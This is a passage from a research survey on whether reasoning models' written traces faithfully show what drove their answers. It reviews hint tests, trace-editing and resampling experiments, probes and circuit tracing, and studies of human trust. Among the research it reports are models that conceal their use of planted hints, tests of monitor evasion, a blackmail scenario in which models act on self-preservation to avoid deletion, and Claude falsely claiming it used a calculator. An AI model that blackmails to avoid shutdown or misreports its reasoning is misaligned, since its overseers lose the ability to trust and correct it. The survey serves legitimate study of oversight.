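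Results on logic puzzles fit this explanation. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave 445 puzzles to R1 and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to discuss that a right hint does not. Some helpful hints may also have made no difference because R1 would have solved those puzzles anyway.

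Zaman and Srivastava tested their view that many omissions only make a trace incomplete. They sampled 128 responses to each question from three small models that were not trained as reasoning models. For the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, they estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of switched answers and c is the number whose traces mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference for any model.

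The measure rises with k whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint, so the rise to 90% is less impressive than it looks. If a model mentions the professor in 13% of its traces on every question, at least one of 16 traces will mention him about 89% of the time. Someone who reads a single trace still has a 13% chance of seeing the professor mentioned. The experiment shows that the model can mention the professor but almost never mentions the other two kinds of hint.

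A trace that mentions a hint in order to dismiss it can also mislead, because a promise to ignore a hint is not evidence that the model ignored it. Guo and colleagues attributed their hints to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had nearly as much as the friend, and in one trace a model reasoned that the user was probably not an expert "but their dog is". In another test, the prompt described the source as a predictor that was never right, yet two of the models still moved towards its answer instead of away from it. Warnings about a source weakened the effect but did not remove it. These models had only two to three billion parameters, and larger ones may resist better.

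### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Prompts don't usually contain a planted answer, so the hint test might exaggerate how often ordinary traces leave out what shaped the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that swap the two items being compared, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so the right answer is Yes to one and No to the other. A model that keeps answering No to both must be wrong about one of them.

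Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly placed them in different hemispheres and answered No in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, its stated reason was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. With other pairs, models changed the facts instead, giving a film different release dates in the two questions.

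The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points over ten runs of each, and if the model leaned towards Yes or No across all questions of that kind, in the direction that would explain the error. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.37% (18 pairs) for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 2 unfaithful pairs with a short thinking budget and 12 with a long one. With the short budget it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the long budget it sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or No.

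A hint-test score covers only answers that a known influence has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues instead divide by all the pairs, including the many where no bias was strong enough to affect the answer, and their criteria miss weak biases altogether. R1's figure of 0.37% therefore doesn't show that its traces are faithful more than 99% of the time.

The cause is also less certain than in a hint test. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording might make the model recall different facts and so reach a different answer. In that case, each trace could accurately show the model reasoning from bad information. They think it more likely that the model justifies its answer after the fact, partly because its activations already contain some information about the bias before the reasoning begins. In an earlier version of the paper, they pointed out that a reader cannot tell from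 a single trace whether a model is unfaithful or faithful but wrong. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the answers to both questions.

They found a different problem in answers to difficult mathematics competition questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended thinking switched off, was asked to find every whole number n for which an equation has solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although it had written down no such examination. Its final answer was correct.

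### Hints that take work to read

Most of these hints are limited as tests of what a trace can reveal, because a model can act on "the answer is C" without writing anything down. A commenter on the forum version of Anthropic's paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, argued that the results therefore shouldn't much reduce hopes of catching dangerous behaviour in traces. Planning to deceive a developer, for example, takes several steps that build on each other, and the model may have to write them in the trace. Anthropic also conceded that its tasks were not hard enough to require a trace.

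Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished traces that justify an answer after the fact from traces in which the model does part of the computation. They then gave Gemini models hints that pointed to a wrong answer, either a simple hint that put the answer in a tag next to the question or a complex one that gave a rule for calculating it.

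Dhoot gives an example of a complex hint in a forum account of the replication. The model has to number the letters from A = 0, add the numbers for X and D, and divide by 4. The remainder gives the answer. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C. The Gemini models could not reliably work out such hints without writing down the steps. Dhoot and colleagues report that the models often followed simple hints and frequently concealed doing so. They report that the models followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance would predict, and often wrote out the calculation when they did.

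Most of the eleven models in the replication behaved the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always disclosed doing so. Silent following stayed 5 percentage points above the no-hint level for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, and 17 points above it for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. The researchers tested each model only on questions it could usually answer without a hint. When they removed this filter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it followed complex hints about twice as often, probably because a hint is more useful when the model can't answer the question by itself.

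Silent following could drop because models write out their use of the hint or because the hint stops changing their answers. Much of the drop comes from hints no longer changing answers. When the researchers asked the models only to decode the hints, with a trace available, nearly all succeeded nearly every time. The models could therefore have worked out the hints during the main test, but they mostly did not act on them.

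*Necessity protects chain-of-thought monitoring by prevention* (2026), a five-week course project on three small models, had a similar problem. A suggested wrong answer changed at most 2.2% of answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 4% to 41% on multiple-choice questions that mainly required recall. Only 13 mathematics answers switched across all three models, too few to measure how often the traces mentioned the suggestion. On the recall questions, one model switched its answer 489 times, and its traces mentioned the suggestion in one of those cases.

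METR got around this by telling the models to use the clues. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, which are very hard to guess. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without help, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. There were 131 clues, some of them disguised as emails or computer code. To measure whether a clue required written reasoning, METR asked the model to decode it immediately, without writing a trace, and recorded how often it succeeded.

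In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a trace, METR found only three where the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it. This result depends on counting a trace as faithful if it does either. When METR counted only traces that mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. Under the looser definition, a trace passes if it does the clue's arithmetic while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream. Such a trace shows the calculation that produced the answer but misstates where the numbers came from, so it is not fully faithful.

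METR also argues that a monitor may not need a faithful trace. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the mathematics problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem itself. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was easy enough for the first model to read without writing a trace. A trace that shows the model struggling with a hard problem and then suddenly producing the right number looks suspicious even if it never mentions a clue.

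The test made detection easier in one respect, because the runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve and those without clues involved problems it could. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. If 1 run in 100 used a clue, a monitor with these error rates would raise about four false alarms for every correct one. METR had also told the models to use the clues, which may have led them to write about the clues more than they otherwise would have.

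### Which influences have to appear in the trace

How much a model needs a trace to decode a hint depends on the model as well as the hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need as the difference between a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with and without a trace. They used five kinds of hint, each at three levels of difficulty. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, the difference was at most 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. For simple logical puzzles, most models needed no trace, but gpt-oss-120b was much less accurate without one.

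Harder versions did not always increase the need to write out reasoning. One possible reason is that the multiplication hints require only the remainder after dividing by 4. That depends on the last two digits of each number, so adding digits at the front does not make the calculation harder for a model that knows the shortcut.

Models often wrote out their use of these hints even when they could have decoded them without writing a reasoning trace. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. This is encouraging for people who read traces, but training could change this habit. Models may also need to write less as they learn to do more reasoning without writing it out (discussed later).

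The argument from difficulty is therefore a good reason to use traces to check work that a model can't do without writing. If a coding agent needs many dependent steps to plan sabotage, at least some of those steps should appear in the trace, as long as it remains readable. A reader can also follow the calculation behind a hard mathematical answer, even if the trace is wrong about where some of the numbers came from.

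But even on a hard task, the trace can omit something that influenced the answer. A model may need to write pages of calculation to solve the chemistry question, but it can defer to the professor without mentioning him. Anthropic's finding that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions fits this. METR likewise expects traces to be unreliable for simple behaviours, such as considering an applicant's race or sex when reviewing a CV, agreeing with a user to please them, or acting slightly differently during a test.

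Topic restrictions belong in the same group. R1 can recognise a question about Taiwan and give a formulaic reply without a chain of calculations, so its trace need not mention the restriction. A model also needs no such chain to slightly prefer one of two job applicants because of a first name. Its trace may compare their experience accurately and at length without mentioning the name.

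## Editing the trace: experiments on whether the written steps do any work

Researchers can test whether the written steps of a trace produce the answer by cutting, corrupting or replacing them. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the steps probably had little to do with it. The audit of R1 made the most extreme edit of this kind by closing the trace before the model could write anything.

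An editing test, unlike a hint test, checks whether the trace itself influences the answer. A trace can pass one test and fail the other. To look for such cases, Zaman and Srivastava took answers whose traces had failed the hint test by never mentioning the hint, replaced each trace with three dots, and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the model had been using its trace.

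### Cutting, corrupting and replacing whole traces

Before reasoning models existed, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of editing a trace in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked a 175-billion-parameter chat model to think step by step about multiple-choice questions from eight tests, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The first edit cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, and the model had to answer immediately. In the second, another model wrote a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The third replaced the trace with rows of dots, to test whether the model simply benefited from having more tokens to compute over. The fourth reworded the trace, to test whether the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss.

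One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. Here the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

The table gives results for five of the eight tests. The last two columns are roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

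| Test | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Removing the whole trace changed more than 60% of algebra answers but less than 10% of school science answers, most of which the model already knew. The accuracy gained from a trace is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but barely increased the number of correct ones.

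Replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so the trace's benefit for this model seems to have come from its content. Larger models relied on the trace less. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion, and on addition problems reliance also fell as the sums got easier.

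A trace can be accurate even if no edit to it changes the answer. A model might multiply 30% by 24% in its activations and also write the multiplication out. The trace would then describe the method the model used, even though the model didn't need the trace to reach the answer. The traces that Lanham and colleagues edited were also far shorter than those of reasoning models, which often run to more than a hundred sentences.

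### Resampling a single step

Cutting a long trace short can hide the steps that matter most. Suppose that a model decides early on to try a certain method and needs fifty more sentences to carry it out. If a researcher forces an answer right after the decision, the model will probably get it wrong, and the decision will look worthless. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. They kept the trace up to a given sentence S, had the model write on from there to an answer 100 times, and did the same with S left in place. Then they discarded the runs in which the replacement sentence meant much the same as S. The importance of S is the distance between the two distributions of answers, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

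importance(S) = D_KL [ p(answer | S replaced by a different idea) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

Take the chemistry question again, with the professor's clue in the prompt. At some point the model writes "I'll compare the bond energies". If it keeps that sentence, 90% of runs end in C, and if it takes another approach, only 10% do. Counting answers simply as C or not C, the importance is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.76

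A sentence that made no difference would score zero. Discarding the similar runs matters a lot here. Suppose the model chooses bond energies in seven out of eight runs at this point. C then comes up in 80% of all the resampled runs, so without the filter we would be comparing 80% with 90%, and the importance would be only 0.04. The filter also makes the estimate noisier, because it leaves only about 12 of the 100 runs. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

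The researchers applied the method to a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten hard mathematics problems, which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked from an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less, although they made up about a third of all sentences. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence, probably because a calculation supplies the number but often follows automatically from an earlier plan. A second distilled model, based on Llama, showed the same pattern.

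One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, four for each of the five base-16 digits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily until the thirteenth sentence, in which the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. The model flagged the conflict with its first answer, rechecked its arithmetic and eventually identified the leading zero it had wrongly counted. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of the thirteenth sentence.

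This is good evidence that written steps can affect a reasoning model's answer. But the researchers chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where a single sentence can most easily change the answer. On a question the model always gets right, almost no sentence would score above zero.

### Edits that a model ignores or undoes

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found further reasons why simple edits can understate a trace's influence. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences into the trace that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces made little difference to the rate of blackmail.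 Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely. Models often ignored or quickly overwrote the handwritten and copied sentences, which fitted badly with the surrounding text. An answer that stays the same after a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the trace has no influence.

The other difficulty is that a deleted idea may come back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including R1-0528. They counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stayed away, then calculated its importance only from runs in which it never returned. Plans to use the affair as a threat were among the most influential sentences. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stayed away after one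 to four removals and had almost no effect (importance of about 0.001 to 0.003).

The trace contains a striking reason that a reader would probably take for the motive, but writing it down seems to have had hardly any influence. The experiment tests only the effect of that sentence. The threat of deletion was still in the emails, where it could affect the model whether or not the trace mentioned it, so a researcher would have to remove the threat from the prompt to test the motive itself. Macar and colleagues likewise say only that they failed to find an effect, and don't claim that self-preservation played no part.

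### How many of the steps matter

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of a typical trace could be removed without changing the answer. They estimated the probability of each answer after each step, for several families of reasoning models. The models usually moved through temporary guesses and then settled on an answer with high confidence, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping the trace once the model had settled shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance.

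Some of the later steps may be real checks, since a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. But if these checks often corrected wrong answers, stopping early would have reduced accuracy more than it did. A long stretch of verification at the end of a trace therefore may not justify extra confidence in the answer.

It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that consequential steps are fairly rare, and that two sentences in which a model checks its own work can look equally important when they are not. Larger language models identified the important steps better than smaller ones, but still scored far below the maximum that measurement noise would allow. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, the models' activations distinguish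 important steps from removable ones, although the text does not.

### Steps that matter but have an unwritten cause

The sentence about bond energies was a cause of the answer C, but that doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Suppose the model writes that sentence in seven out of eight runs when the prompt contains the professor's clue, and in one out of eight when it does not. The clue then raises the share of runs ending in C from 20% to 80%, and its whole effect passes through a sentence about chemistry. Tests that edit the trace would correctly show that the written steps affected the answer. But the trace would still omit the clue, which made the model much more likely to write that sentence. The main limit of editing tests is that they can show that a step affected the answer, but not that the trace includes everything that did.

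Macar and colleagues found this pattern in a distilled R1 model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each question, they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the beginning of the trace, and let the model finish, repeating this with one more sentence of the trace each time. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it could influence the answer only through the pasted text. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence that a reader could identify as the false one. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

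This supports the account of such traces as nudged reasoning, although the 40 traces were hand-picked and all came from one fairly small model.

A second experiment, which used no planted hint, had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each CV to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. Models almost never mention sex or ethnicity in their traces, but the names affected which points appeared there, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, and those points affected the decision. Comparing names typical of Black women and White men, the researchers estimated that 77.5% of the difference in decisions passed through the sentences in the trace. That figure is an average from a regression over eight CVs, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. If the estimate is about right, a rejected candidate could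 correctly learn from the trace that seeming overqualified counted against them, but not that their name had made this point more likely to appear.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati has produced the strongest evidence against reading traces as explanations. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Each training example contained a maze, a search log and a correct path. The log recorded each square that A\*, a standard search algorithm, considered, so a program could check every line of the logs the trained models wrote.

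The researchers trained a second set of models on mazes paired with the correct path but with the log from a different maze. These models learned to solve a maze after writing a search log unrelated to it. They found a valid path in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on the right logs and 10.0% for models trained on paths alone. None of the swapped-log models' correct answers came with a valid log. When trained on another type of maze, the swapped-log models did much better than the others on unfamiliar, cave-like mazes (95.4% against 62.1%).

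Writing a log evidently helped, but its information about the maze cannot have been the reason. The dots that Lanham and colleagues tried did not help, perhaps because nobody had trained their model to use them. Consistency may explain the difference, since performance fell when the researchers swapped only some of the maze logs, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning did not fix the mismatch between logs and answers. In one group of models trained on correct logs, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. However, the validity test is very strict, because a single wrong line makes the whole log invalid and a 4,000-token log has about 800 lines. If each line were right 99.9% of the time, only 45% of such logs would be free of errors.

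Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a general conclusion from these and related experiments: people should stop treating traces as thoughts. They suggest that a trace may work more like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | prompt + trace) > P(correct answer | prompt)

This inequality can hold even if the added text makes no sense to a person. The authors compare the text to the strings of gibberish that can get a model to ignore its safety training. They think a word such as "aha" in a trace doesn't indicate a sudden insight, and that anyone who needs to trust an answer should check the answer itself. They concede that people can find real meaning in traces, but argue that nobody should rely on it. They exclude an agent's calls to outside tools, which must be in a form the tools can process.

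The maze experiments show that a trace can improve a model's answers without containing relevant reasoning, but not that R1's traces work this way. Most of the models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. The group also found that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning about ordinary questions did better than those fine-tuned on correct reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues say that this kind of check is nearly impossible for models on the scale of R1, because their traces are long, ambiguous and written in ordinary language.

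The resampling experiments are more direct evidence about reasoning models because they change what a trained model has just written rather than its training data. In the distilled R1 models, replacing a sentence with one that had a different meaning often led to a different answer, which would be surprising if the content of the trace didn't matter. The position paper's advice against taking a trace at face value still holds, but its suggestion that the link between the text and the answer may be coincidence is too strong for these models.

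### Which steps readers think mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can follow how one step in a trace leads to another. They collected traces from R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B on simple school mathematics problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each with four earlier sentences to choose from, only one of which the later sentence depended on. Participants could also see how the later sentence would have begun without that earlier sentence.

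The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that some wrong options were particularly tempting.

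For example, one problem describes a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference, though most readers would expect the later one to depend on it. This is presumably because the distance is also in the question. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". When it was deleted, the model started on something else.

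The test therefore partly measures redundancy. If the trace or the prompt contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the model uses the fact. The model also always chose its most probable next token, so a tiny shift in probability could produce a different sentence and count as a dependence. The questions were about the next sentence, not the final answer. The result is still a problem for anyone who assumes that each step in a trace follows from the one that seems to support it. Levy and colleagues found that readers agreed on these connections much more often than they were right about them.

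### Traces and trust

People may also trust an answer more because they can see a trace, even if they can't judge whether the trace is any good. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The groups, of 25 people each, saw different explanations. The shares below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

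| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones, so the figures do not really support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was lower with a trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). Each figure in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points may be chance. But the traces did not help people catch mistakes, and people who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Showing people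 arguments for and against the answer looks more promising, since that group accepted the fewest wrong answers.

A larger worry is that people who see an AI's reasoning may set aside what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants agreed with an AI's recommendation 88.7% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 90.7% of the time with an extensive version. When they held crucial information that they had been told the AI lacked, they agreed 77.3% of the time without the reasoning and 81.7% with it. A brief version had almost the same effect as the long one, so the presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its detail. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots with visible thinking, some participants took the time spent thinking as a sign of effort.

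Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 present solutions in six formats and planted errors in some of the solutions. Their 50 participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and often reported high trust and little willingness to check. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so they resemble the tidy summaries that companies show more than raw traces.

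## Measurements inside the model that can be compared with the trace

A researcher who has the model's weights can store its activations as a second record of a run, in addition to the text of the trace. Suppose the model reasons from bond energies to option C in the trace, but its activations already strongly indicated C before it wrote anything. The trace then looks like an after-the-fact justification, and the researcher can discover this without planting a clue.

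Each token has thousands of unlabeled activations at each layer. Researchers mostly interpret them with probes, steering vectors and circuit tracing, which support conclusions of different strength.

### What each method can establish

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. The researcher collects the activations h from many runs and labels each run, for instance 1 if the model went on to choose C and 0 if it did not. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

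P(label = 1) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Researchers test the probe on runs it was not trained on and usually report its AUROC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random run labelled 1 than to a random run labelled 0, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. In the chemistry example, a probe could almost certainly detect that the prompt contains a professor's opinion, because the network has processed the prompt. It could detect this even in a run where the opinion didn't affect the answer.

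Steering tests whether the information matters. The researcher averages the activations from runs with some property, averages those from runs without it, and takes the difference. Adding a multiple of this steering vector while the model runs should strengthen the property, and subtracting it should weaken it:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

If subtracting a "professor" vector lowered the share of runs ending in C from 80% towards 20%, that would be good evidence that the model was using the professor's opinion. But a large α can push the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, which may itself change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore also try vectors of similar size that point in unrelated directions.

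Circuit tracing aims to follow a computation from the prompt to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the neurons, made of 30 million "features", many of which match a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the output. They checked the graph by inhibiting or swapping features in Claude itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

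Such a graph can show intermediate steps that a probe or a steering vector would miss, but it covers only part of the computation. The replacement model reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, and the method does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

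### Adding two numbers and working backwards

In one of those cases, Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and got a sum near 92. The other used a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph did not show this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through training that did not depend on how anyone would describe the method.

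Claude gave this account after answering, so it is more an example of self-description than of a reasoning trace. Other examples are closer to a trace because Claude wrote out steps on the way to an answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed Claude computing the square root of 64, as its text suggested. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that Claude was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a computation that their method misses.

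In the third version, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied, though the true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. According to the graph, Claude had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new one, but in the square-root problem it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

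A hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer and that the text did not mention this. The graph also shows how the suggestion affected the answer, through a division that runs in the opposite direction to the written calculation. It does not show why Claude used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which made their task easier than auditing a trace for an unknown influence.

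### Reading the answer before the trace states it

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each prompt, but researchers can run a trained probe on thousands of traces. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out when a model's final answer becomes readable from its activations. They tested R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning.

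At many points along each trace, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, they cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report any answer it pointed to. An ordinary linear probe on a single token did no better than chance. The probe that worked learned which tokens to weight most and pooled their activations.

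On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began much lower and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the accuracies rose over the trace. In the table, a value near zero means that the column's method and Gemini's reading of the text improved at nearly the same pace.

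| Model | Questions | Probe against text | Forced answer against text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | MMLU (easier) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1-0528 | GPQA-Diamond (harder) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU (easier) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond (harder) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's written reasoning therefore lagged far behind its activations on easy questions but kept up with them on hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

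In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU (41%), the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from beginning to end. One of these traces was for a question about the meaning of "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer for an older version of the language, then switched at about the point where R1 noted the difference between versions in the trace.

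Boppana and colleagues call the New World Order kind of trace "performative". The word suggests pretence, which the measurements don't establish. Gemini could report an answer only once the text pointed to one, so a trace that reviews four options before choosing would produce the same gap even if the review were a real check on a strong first guess. The trace does leave out how predictable its conclusion already was. The later text also added little accuracy on these questions. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy.

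Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. These steps are only a weak sign that R1 is really uncertain, because they also occur when the probe's confidence never moves. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the internal shift or the written one came first.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the same link to difficulty in five small non-reasoning models. They probed the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the models began to reason. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction. Written steps also helped most on logical deduction, where they raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy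 from 65.4% to 89.6%.

A probe that predicts the answer early in the trace may be detecting the type of question rather than a decision the model has already made. To check for this, researchers can test how well the prompt text predicts the answer without any activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, the prompt text alone predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Probes did no better, within the margin of error, through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at its end. The decision seems to have formed late in that setting, but the final figure may be high only because the probe detects what the model has just written.

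### Changing a decision and reading the new justification

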